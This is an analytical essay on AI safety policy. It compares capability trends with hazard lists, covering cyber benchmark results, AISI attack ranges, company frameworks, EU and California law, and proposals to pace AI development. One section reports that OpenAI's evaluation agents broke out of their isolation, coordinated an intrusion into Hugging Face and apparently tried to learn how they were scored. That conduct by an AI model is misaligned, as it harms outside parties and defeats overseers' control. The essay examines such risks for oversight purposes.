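Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the cyber trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from its results on ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's cyber ranges and Anthropic's own benchmark on stealing from smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency).

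Epoch found that some sceptics were partly right to say Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5, because they were looking at an early version of the model. The version Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger. Several benchmarks in the original comparison were also close to saturation, which hid the difference.

The evidence was much less clear for finding flaws, the other half of an attack. The number of serious flaws that 21 large organisations reported in their software rose around the time of Mythos Preview's release, to 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with that much money. AISLE, a security start-up, reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic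 had showcased, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned.

"Cyber capability" covers at least two skills, finding flaws and building exploits, which may have arrived at different times. Models were already very good at finding flaws before Mythos Preview, while their ability to build exploits improved suddenly with it. Neither an overall score nor a single cybersecurity score can show this difference.

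Mythos Preview's overall capability is harder to establish, because Epoch's data from September include no general score for it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd cites an outside estimate of about 161 on Epoch's scale, which he had heard was slightly too high. According to Epoch AI, the industry's best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and the trend line stood at about 159.5 when Anthropic announced the model. A score of 161 would put the model only about a month ahead of that trend.

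| Model | Position on the cyber trend | Position on the overall trend |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 months ahead (3 to 13) | About 1 month ahead (outside estimate) |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 months ahead (1 to 5) | About 1 month behind |

Anthropic's internal index, the source of the slope ratio, seems to give a different result. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend line that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, which is about five months ahead. But the two measurements are not independent, because the outside estimate of 161 is a conversion of Anthropic's own data, as a reader of Todd's article pointed out. They differ largely because they compare Mythos Preview with different trends. It was far ahead of the trend for Anthropic's earlier models, but roughly on the trend for the industry's best models. Todd suggests that Anthropic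 may simply have caught up.

The industry trend is the fairer comparison because Epoch's cyber trend also covers all developers. On that basis, someone watching only overall capability in April would have seen an ordinary new leader and missed a jump of more than half a year in exploit-building. But the uncertainty is large. Scores near 160 on Epoch's index have a margin of about three points either way, or two and a half months, and Mythos Preview's cyber lead could be as small as three months. GPT-5.5 was also further ahead in cyber than overall, and its overall score doesn't depend on Anthropic's data.

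These comparisons can reveal a jump, but they can't show whether hacking ability has grown faster than overall capability in the long run, because the method in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* scales every specialised index to rise at the same pace as the general one. Epoch had to add 34 cyber benchmarks to build the current cyber index because the general index contains almost none. The general score therefore reflects hacking ability only as far as hacking draws on skills such as programming and reasoning.

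### How steady growth can produce a sudden hazard

A hazard can arrive suddenly even when the underlying ability improves steadily. Most serious attacks have many steps, and one failure can ruin the whole attempt. METR mentions this as a possible reason why longer tasks are harder for AI models, because the chance of completing a task may be the product of the chances of completing each step. If ten steps are independent and equally hard, the chance of completing all ten is the chance of completing one, raised to the tenth power.

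| Reliability on each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.03% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Each row represents about the same gain in capability. In Epoch's logistic formula with a slope of 1, it takes about 1.6 units to go from 45% to 80%, from 80% to 95%, or from 95% to 99%. If capability grows by 1.6 units a year, the model is useless for the task in the first year and usually succeeds by the third. Completed attacks would be almost absent at first and then rise sharply, but overall capability would rise in a straight line, so no one could tell from it alone in which year attacks would start to succeed.

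The Last Ones, a test run by the AI Security Institute (AISI), simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. In runs limited to 10 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), AISI found that the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The best run up to then, by any model at any token limit, reached step 22. Two months later, the April version of Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

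If the steps were equally hard and the first failure ended a run, these results would imply a reliability of about 63% per step for GPT-4o, 91% for Opus 4.6 and 98% for Mythos Preview. Their chances of completing all 32 steps would then be practically zero, 5% and 60%. The calculation is rough, partly because AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens in its later tests, which alone improves results considerably. But it shows that models can go from never finishing to finishing most runs without a large increase in underlying skill.

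CyScenarioBench, a set of complete simulated attacks built by the security firm Irregular, shows a similar pattern. Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark, which both score about 153 on Epoch's general index, completed none of the runs. Claude Opus 4.8, at 158, completed 17%, and Mythos Preview, at an estimated 161, completed 29%. This order fits the weak form. But the five points between Muse Spark and Opus 4.8 represent only about four months of progress at the industry's usual pace, and nobody could have predicted from the general index the score at which models would start completing runs.

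The ten-step model leaves out two kinds of retry that affect when a hazard arrives. An AI agent can notice a mistake and try again, so one failed step needn't end the attempt. An attacker can also repeat the whole attack. At 11% per attempt, ten independent attempts give a 68% chance of at least one success. This is an upper estimate because real attempts aren't fully independent, since a model that lacks a necessary skill will fail every time. Repeating an attack on a computer network takes little effort unless the defenders notice, whereas each attempt at making a biological agent uses up materials and takes weeks of work. The same reliability could therefore make a model dangerous in cybersecurity well before it was dangerous in biology.

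Testers can get earlier warning by counting how many steps of an attack a model completes. AISI could see the average number of steps rising for more than a year before any model completed them all. But that warning comes from hazard testing. Testers can't tell from overall scores how many steps an attack has or which ones models still fail.

### Narrow tools

A biological design tool is an AI model trained on data such as protein or DNA sequences. It predicts how a sequence will behave or proposes new ones, and it may be unable to answer a simple question in English. Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised models may score low on its index even if they are very capable in their own field. A tool that can't be tested on at least four of the index's benchmarks gets no score. The leading biological design tool could therefore improve enormously without affecting the capability trend.

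Suppose a project has ten steps, and a team can complete nine of them 95% of the time each, but the tenth, designing a biological sequence, only 20% of the time. The whole project would succeed 13% of the time. A design tool that raised the tenth step's success rate to 99% would raise the project's to 62%, even if the people, the laboratory and the best general model stayed the same.

This is a strong counterexample to the claim that danger always appears in overall scores, but it applies mainly to skilled teams. A novice would probably fail at several of the other nine steps, and might not know what to ask the tool or how to judge its answer. A general model that can run specialised software and explain the results would help with both problems. The danger from a novice using a narrow tool may therefore still depend largely on how capable general models are, though it may hardly depend on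 them when the user is an expert group with its own laboratory.

### Equal scores, different strengths

The single score also hides differences between general models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro have nearly the same score on Epoch's index, so the index is little help in judging which is better at hacking or virology. Two models could both score 160 overall while one scored 165 in cybersecurity and the other 155, a gap equal to more than eight months of progress at the industry's usual pace.

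GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, is better at cyber tasks than its overall score would suggest. The AI Security Institute found that, on 70 of its cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, the most cyber-capable models released four months earlier. GLM-5.2's overall score is 152, compared with 155 and 156 for the other two. Based on those scores, an evaluator would have expected it to be about two and a half to three and a half months behind them.

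A three-month underestimate is small, and the margins on the three overall scores overlap a little. It still matters because GLM-5.2 is an open model, which anyone can download and run. A developer can't add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded, so an evaluator can't correct the mistake later.

### Do general models lead anyway?

A defender of trend-watching can accept all these cases and still argue that the most capable general models are also the most dangerous on most hazards. If so, evaluators could use the trend to identify which models to worry about, even if they couldn't use it to predict exactly when each hazard will appear.

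In cybersecurity, there is good evidence that danger rises in step with overall capability. GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the two models at the top of Epoch's general index in November, and it beat AISI's hardest network in the least time and at the lowest cost. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in its FrontierCyber suite, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous general model. The progress came from models built for general use. GLM-5.2 isn't an exception, because it matched older leaders, not current ones.

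The claim is also nearly true by definition for automated AI research. This research consists largely of programming, mathematics and experiments, which make up much of any overall capability score. In addition, one of Anthropic's two conditions for the automated AI research threshold is a rate of overall progress.

The evidence that danger rises with overall capability is weaker for known biological weapons. The strong correlations from 2024 come from multiple-choice questions. On harder tasks, a newer model can do worse than older ones, as Mythos Preview did at evading DNA suppliers' checks. Evaluators can rank models on parts of the work, but they have largely not measured the most important correlation, between overall capability and people's success in a real laboratory.

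Specialised tools may well be better than general models at designing new biological weapons, and a general index leaves those tools out. An evaluator who tested only the models at the top of the index could miss the system that contributes most to this hazard.

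## Can a list of hazards be complete?

The case against relying on a list of hazards has three premises:

1. A list contains only hazards that someone foresaw.
2. General-purpose AI systems acquire abilities that nobody set out to build.
3. Some of those abilities could be dangerous in ways that no item on the list covers.

If all three are true, a model can pass the tests for every listed hazard and still be dangerous. Developers conceded much of this early on. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called its own list "almost certainly not exhaustive". *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluators will probably overlook some threats, and that the problem will get worse as AI systems become more capable.

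### Testing the premises

The first premise is nearly true by definition, but a broad item can cover cases its writers didn't foresee. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks includes "novel strategies", so a model could reach it by a method nobody had thought of.

A list can also name abilities that many different disasters would require. In 2023, for example, OpenAI looked for the smallest set of "tripwires" that would cover any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. One was model autonomy, the ability to act and gain resources with little human direction. An AI system acting against human wishes might do harm in a way nobody predicted, but it would probably still need autonomy.

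OpenAI moved away from this approach in its *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025). To track a hazard, the company now has to identify a causal path to severe harm and have tests that closely follow the potential for that harm. It kept AI self-improvement on the main list but moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to a set of "research categories", which have no capability thresholds, because it thought the threat models were not mature enough. An unforeseen hazard can't meet these criteria, since nobody can trace the path to a harm they haven't thought of. Mowshowitz considers this a fatal flaw, especially for autonomy. The criteria do help in practice, because evaluators know what to test for each item.

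There is good evidence for the second premise. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error in software. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts, so the first test had missed an ability the model already had.

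But evaluators can foresee an ability that developers didn't plan. Skill at hacking comes partly from skill at programming, for example, and hazard lists have included hacking since 2023. The dangerous abilities with the best evidence by late 2026, in hacking, biology and AI research, all fall under items that Shevlane and colleagues named in 2023. This record is good but biased, because evaluators mostly find the abilities they test for.

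The argument therefore depends mainly on the third premise, which has the least direct evidence. Barnett and Thiergart's main example is hypothetical. They suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might notice biological threats that people miss.

### How much a clean result is worth

Even if all three premises are true, a clean result can still be very informative. Suppose that before testing, a model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous ability on the list and a 3% chance of having one that isn't. If the tests catch nine out of ten listed abilities, a clean result lowers the first chance to about 1% and leaves the second at 3%, so the total falls from about 13% to 4%.

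About three quarters of the remaining danger now comes from outside the list. Perfect tests would lower the total only from 4% to 3%, so evaluators would then do better to search for missing hazards than to improve the existing tests.

This calculation treats listed and unlisted abilities as independent. They are probably correlated, so a model that is too weak for every listed hazard is probably too weak for most unlisted ones. This is less and less reassuring for the leading models, which now pass many of the tests that a model must fail for a hazard to be ruled out.

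### The missing cyber row

The clearest case of a list that left out its developer's main worry is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which was in force when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic was most worried about cyberattacks, but the policy's table of four thresholds has no row for them.

In the system card, Anthropic went through all four.

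| Listed threat | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Catastrophic risk very low but not negligible, given the safeguards |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Catastrophic risk low, with substantial uncertainty, even with a general release |
| Misaligned models | Risk very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| Automated research | Threshold not crossed, but with less confidence than for any earlier model |

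None of these conclusions ruled out a general release, and Anthropic withheld the model anyway because of what it could do in cybersecurity.

It is fair to Anthropic to read the list as having a narrower purpose, rather than as having failed. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and a wave of computer break-ins might be very damaging without reaching that level. The company also states that the policy "is not designed to be comprehensive" and should stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. But on this reading, outsiders can't treat a clean result on the four rows as evidence that a model is safe to release.

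The case does little to support the first premise, because Anthropic had foreseen the hazard. It tested the model's hacking ability itself and gave outside groups access to test for cyber risks, loss of control, weapons and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's thresholds did not cover cyberattacks, so a company that tested only for the hazards in its own table would have missed them.

Anthropic revised the policy three times between April and July. One revision rewrote the threshold for new weapons, but none added a cyber row. After Mythos Preview, the omission can't be an oversight. Anthropic will therefore rely on its judgement at the time to decide about the next model with similar skills, and outsiders will have no published threshold to hold the company to.

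### What companies have added and removed

Other changes to company lists also involved hazards that people already knew about.

| Date | Company | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Added automated AI research | AI could advance faster than people can evaluate its risks |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Reduced self-replication from a threshold to a prompt for more testing | At the level first chosen, it did not call for stronger safeguards |
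| April 2025 | OpenAI | Removed persuasion | It does not fit the company's definition of severe harm |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Moved nuclear and radiological weapons to research | Physical barriers are high, and full study requires classified information |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added harmful manipulation | The company had done research on how AI manipulates people and how to evaluate it |
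| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Added lower warning levels in some areas | To spot less extreme risks sooner |

Persuasion is the most revealing case because two companies made opposite decisions about it within five months. OpenAI defines a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. It decided that persuasion did not meet this definition and that many of the problems persuasion raises needed solutions across society. It planned to rely on its rules for how models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

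This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 2023 description of a model at the Critical level, which could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest and would therefore be "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". Such a model could surely do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's decision is easier to defend if the company thought such a model was implausible or impossible to test for, since its criteria also require a hazard to be plausible and measurable.

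Mowshowitz objected that persuasion had not even become a research category. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, was more cautious, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue, and that AI's persuasive power in politics was still disputed.

Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind includes manipulation in its list of hazards. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) says that people could misuse a highly manipulative model to cause harm on a severe scale. A clean result on Google DeepMind's full list therefore covers manipulation, which a clean result on OpenAI's list leaves open.

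### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation worked together to break into Hugging Face, an outside company. METR investigated and found that the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

Several listed hazards come close to describing this.

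| Listed hazard | What it covers | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks (OpenAI and Google DeepMind) | The ability to carry out or help with serious attacks | A model's ability does not show whether it will attack a target outside the test |
| Long-range autonomy (OpenAI, research only) | Carrying out a severe attack without human direction | No threshold |
| Undermining safeguards (OpenAI, research only) | Deception, sabotage, and colluding with AI systems that oversee the model | No threshold, and no mention of collusion among agents doing the same task |
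| Misaligned systems (Anthropic) | Sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | The break-in was probably not that severe |

A cyber test could have detected the agents' ability to break in, but none of these items would have revealed that a large group of agents might coordinate an attack during a test.

OpenAI had nevertheless foreseen part of the problem. Its 2025 framework warned that a model with both hacking skill and long-range autonomy might get around sandboxes (isolated environments for running code) and monitoring, which could weaken the company's control over every other risk. The failure was partly in practice, because OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered all training and other runs in which models used tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Jakub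 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, drew the lesson that "for AI, you should expect the unexpected" (quoted in Constantin).

OpenAI's framework also had a weakness in timing, because its High threshold mainly requires safeguards before release and the break-in happened during testing. The company concluded that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" its current framework.

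A listed threshold worked much better the following month, because cyber capability was already on the list and nobody had to argue about whether it was important. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company decided, within days of seeing new test results, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its Astra model. The company then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, including outside training and evaluations.

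### Finding what the list leaves out

Defenders of lists have several replies to the incompleteness argument, and all of them involve doing more than working through the items.

Open-ended testing lets people explore a model without a fixed set of questions. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart say testers have to be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. Developers can give testers an advantage, such as a version of the model without safety training, but testers lose it if attackers steal the model or the developer lets anyone download it. Testing for misalignment is harder, because a misaligned system might use abilities that no human tester drew out.

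Incident reporting doesn't require anyone to foresee the hazard. After the July break-in, OpenAI paused work in which its leading models could run code or reach the internet, then required stronger isolation before much of it could resume. These measures limit many kinds of misbehaviour, including ones that nobody has named. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* included incident response and disclosure in its account of the company's safety practices. Reporting requires an incident to happen first, so it works well for hazards that show up in small accidents but not at all for a hazard that first appears as a catastrophe.

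A company can also commit to looking for unlisted risks. In 2023 OpenAI promised to search continually for "unknown unknowns". Anthropic's policy treats its listed threats as a minimum and requires its regular risk reports to explain how the company chose which threats to assess. Anthropic's requirement is easier to enforce, because an outside reviewer can check whether a company explained its choices but can't easily tell whether it searched hard enough.

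The remaining reply is that companies can keep revising their lists, and they do so often. Anthropic's policy has had nine versions since September 2023, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* lists four versions of the framework between May 2024 and April 2026. Revision can also improve existing items. In 2023, one way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical cyber level was to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects", which is close to impossible. The 2025 wording requires such exploits only in many well-protected critical systems, so the warning would come much earlier.

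But a list has to be revised before the danger appears. Barnett and Thiergart point out that developers count on seeing weaker, precursor abilities first. These might appear too soon before the dangerous ability for the next scheduled test to catch them, or both might appear at once. Companies can also be slow to act when the warning is clear. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, it announced its plan to rewrite the framework, eleven days after concluding that Astra might already have reached that level.

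### A trend has gaps too

An overall capability trend doesn't name hazards, so it can't omit any, but it also can't show which hazard has emerged. If Anthropic had known only that Mythos Preview was far above the company's earlier trend, it would have had no reason to offer the model to cyber defenders first rather than prepare for a biological threat.

A trend also depends on a list, the benchmarks used to calculate the score. Epoch's general index, for instance, contains almost no cyber benchmarks. If no benchmark measures manipulation, a model could become much better at manipulation with little effect on its score. These gaps are harder to notice than a missing row in a table of hazards because the result is a single number that appears to cover everything.

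The July incident would have been at least as hard to predict from a capability trend, because an index scores models one at a time and the incident depended on what many agents did together. A sharp rise in overall capability could still have been a reason to search more widely, since a model that is suddenly better at many things is more likely to have untested abilities.

### How a list directs attention

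Companies tend to list hazards they can measure, and then test for those. OpenAI explicitly requires a tracked hazard to be measurable. One reason it gave for moving nuclear weapons off its main list was that nobody can fully study their development without classified information. The need for classified information is a good reason to expect weak tests, but it doesn't make the hazard smaller.

The same thing happens within a single item on a list. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics, weapons development and AI, but the company tests only AI research for now, partly because it is easier to assess. OpenAI has one category for biological and chemical weapons. It prioritizes biological tests and uses them to judge whether a model has reached the thresholds for the whole category. This priority makes sense because biological weapons could do more damage, but a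 model that was unusually good at chemistry could get too low a rating.

Google DeepMind's work on manipulation shows the benefits of this attention. When the company added manipulation to its list of hazards in 2025, a representative told Axios that it had developed a new suite of evaluations with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). A study by Google DeepMind (2026) randomly assigned people to one of three groups: one without AI, one with a model explicitly steered towards manipulation, and one with a model not explicitly steered that way. The researchers compared participants' attitudes before and after, and measured their behaviour. They wanted to know how well manipulation worked and how readily the model attempted it, so that they could build more targeted safeguards. Listing the hazard may have encouraged this work, but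 the company's research on manipulation had begun earlier and was part of the reason for listing it.

There is less evidence that attention to listed hazards takes effort away from unlisted ones. Anthropic found in 2024 that testing every three months left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods, so it extended the interval to six months. This shows that routine testing can take time from other safety work, but not that the other work would have uncovered unlisted hazards. Mythos Preview is evidence against the claim, since Anthropic tested its hacking ability thoroughly despite having no threshold for it.

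OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in 2025 but said it would keep studying the subject, while Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own list the same year. If both companies published how much staff time and testing they devoted to the subject before and after 2025, outsiders could see how much difference being listed makes.

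## What each kind of warning can trigger

A developer who learns that a model can help make a biological weapon knows roughly what to do next: filter biological requests, restrict who can use the model, and protect its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. If the warning is instead that overall capability is growing twice as fast as before, the developer knows mainly that there is less time than expected, which supports more frequent tests, outside review, earlier work on safeguards, or a slower pace.

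Version 2.1 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic used from March 2025, paired findings with safeguards explicitly.

| Finding about a model | Required response |
|---|---|
| Significantly helps people with basic training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Protection against misuse, and against theft by attackers other than states |
| Substantially helps moderately resourced state programmes develop such weapons | Probably stricter versions of both |
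| Fully automates the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | The same protection against theft, and a written case that risks from misaligned models are acceptable |
| Dramatically speeds up AI progress | Protection against theft by states, and a similar written case |
| Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks | Nothing fixed: consult experts, run tests, consider restricted access or release in stages |

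The warning in the fourth row is the closest to a finding about overall capability trends, and it triggers the most general response. Better security makes sense there because anyone who stole the model could use it to speed up their own research, whatever they planned to build.

### Laws that select by compute and assess by hazard

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, combines the two approaches. It puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act ties this risk to overall capability, specifically to "high-impact capabilities" that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer then has two weeks to notify the European Commission, and can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model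 below this threshold as having systemic risk, using criteria such as benchmark results and number of users.

The next stage uses named hazards. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way to show compliance. Signatories must assess four risks for every model the Act selects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed, so in Europe they must assess hazards missing from their own lists of thresholds: manipulation for both companies and cyberattacks for Anthropic.

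California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the same two stages but leaves more to the developer.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | More than 10^26 operations, with the main duties only for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Named risks | The four above, plus any others the developer identifies | Expert-level help with mass-casualty weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; escape from human control |
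| Who sets the thresholds | The developer, within the Code's criteria | The developer, in a framework it must publish |
| Regular reports | Before release, then generally every six months for the developer's most capable models | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Approval before release | Not required, though the Commission can have a model withdrawn | Not required |

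SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's threshold is much higher, at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The European Code also makes some use of trends. Signatories must estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk. Between full assessments, they must also run lighter tests at points they define by time, compute or stage of development.

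### How well compute stands in for capability

Compute is convenient for a law because developers know the figure before they test a model, but its link to capability has weakened.

As methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. If methods become three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, a developer three years later could match GPT-4 with a twenty-seventh of that, or about 7 × 10^23. That is less than a tenth of the European threshold. Over the same three years, the leading developers' training runs have grown far past the threshold, so a model above it is no longer necessarily among the most advanced.

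Later stages of training also matter more than they did. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, but had capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. If those scores are on Epoch's scale, as they appear to be, the gap equals about 19 months of progress at the industry's recent pace. Both laws count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but an operation used there can add far more or far less capability than one used for pretraining. Neither law counts the compute a finished model uses to reason for longer, and a specialised biological tool may be dangerous with very little compute of any kind.

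These faults are tolerable when compute is used only to decide who has to run hazard tests, since the usual result of including a harmless model is an unnecessary assessment. They would be much more serious if a regulator treated compute as a measure of danger.

### A retest rule from 2025

Anthropic's 2025 policy required a full assessment of any model that was "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. Anthropic defined this as either a fourfold gain in effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more computing power, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities. It used calendar time for the second criterion because it had no metric for those improvements.

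The two triggers worked well together in principle. If effective compute grows 9-fold a year, a fourfold gain takes about 7.6 months, so the six-month limit triggers a new test first. If the pace doubles, a fourfold gain takes 3.8 months and triggers the test before the six-month limit does. Tests therefore become more frequent as progress speeds up, without anyone having to declare an acceleration. Anthropic no longer uses this rule, but the idea is still useful because it links the trend to the testing of named hazards.

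### How much time is left

A hazard test can show how far a model is from a threshold, and a growth rate turns that distance into time. Suppose a model's score on some hazard has to grow by a factor k to reach the threshold, and the score doubles every d months. After t months it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/d). Setting this equal to k gives:

months left = d × log₂(k)

Here log₂(k) is the number of doublings still needed. If the score must grow fourfold and doubles every four months, the two remaining doublings will take eight months. If growth becomes twice as fast, the doubling time falls to two months and only four months remain, although the model's latest hazard score is the same.

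The effect on testing is larger than the effect on lead time, because safeguards take time to build. The next test must come early enough for the developer to finish the safeguards if it shows the threshold approaching. If they take three months to build, the test must happen at least three months before the expected crossing.

| Growth still needed | Months left, doubling every 4 months | Next test due within | Months left, doubling every 2 months | Next test due within |
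|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4 | 1 month | 2 | Already too late |
| 4-fold | 8 | 5 months | 4 | 1 month |
| 8-fold | 12 | 9 months | 6 | 3 months |
| 16-fold | 16 | 13 months | 8 | 5 months |

In the fourfold case, doubling the pace halves the lead time but cuts the longest safe interval from five months to one. A fixed six-month schedule would already be slightly too slow at the old pace, and at the new one the model would cross the threshold two months before its next test.

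Accelerations of nearly this size have happened. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its general index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. If a hazard score had sped up by as much, a lead time of 8 months would have shrunk to about 4.2 months.

The formula gives unreliable answers for most hazards because its inputs are poor. A score that is wrong by a factor of two shifts the answer by one doubling time, so if the doubling time is four months, an answer of 8 months could really be 4 or 12. The doubling time is also uncertain, as the AI Security Institute's revision of its hacking estimate shows. For biological weapons there is usually no score to use, because nobody knows what test result would correspond to the threshold.

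Smooth growth is also an assumption, and Claude Mythos Preview arrived about seven months ahead of the cyber trend. A jump of that size would cut an eight-month margin to one month. Developers therefore need to test every significantly stronger model before they use it, as well as testing on a schedule. They can use the trend to decide when to shorten the schedule if the hazard grows faster when overall capability does, but the evidence for that is much better in hacking than in biology.

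### Proposals to slow the pace

More frequent tests help only if people can prepare safeguards between them. In 2026 a growing number of people in the industry concluded that safeguards might not be ready in time, and proposed slowing AI progress. In late July, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for "pacing the frontier". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase to mean controlling when AI systems above a given capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction.

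Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the idea in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is a trend finding that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second combines an incident with a forecast of capability growth. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents, more capable but no better aligned, could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

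He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company with the same kind of access as employees, common safety standards and limits on pace among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how advanced AI goes wrong, so extra time would have helped little. Current models are worth studying, and he believes that even a year or two of extra work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

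On 30 November came Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with five principles for a US law. It still rejects stopping AI development as infeasible and undesirable. Three of the principles cover risk assessments, mandatory testing and embedded evaluators. The other two would limit progress in different ways:

- **A speed limit.** Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait.
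- **Capability thresholds.** The government could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a threshold without matching gains in safety and security.

Amodei calls the second of these "pacing", but it works much like the thresholds in company policies, since progress may go as fast as safeguards allow. Only the waiting period applies regardless of test results.

### Anthropic's release pause and its other steps

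Anthropic announced several voluntary measures with the essay, three weeks after telling investors that it had reached its own threshold for the pace of progress. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, which delayed some launches. It also put off pretraining its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest, and promised that when it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for capability research in the first 14 days after training. Parekh (2026) points out in *AI*, a newsletter article on the essay, that Anthropic can still use the model for safety and security work during that time.

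The release pause is a response to named hazards involving misuse. It keeps the models from the public until a particular safeguard is good enough. Anthropic can still use its models internally, so the pause does little to slow AI research. The 14-day wait restricts research inside the company but doesn't affect the public.

No US law would have required the company to take these steps, and it decides for itself when its classifiers are good enough. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) notes that the 14-day wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may get longer.

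*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much time such measures would gain. The estimates come from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much stronger slowdown.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
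| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide distributions. Lifland assumes that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. He also assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous.

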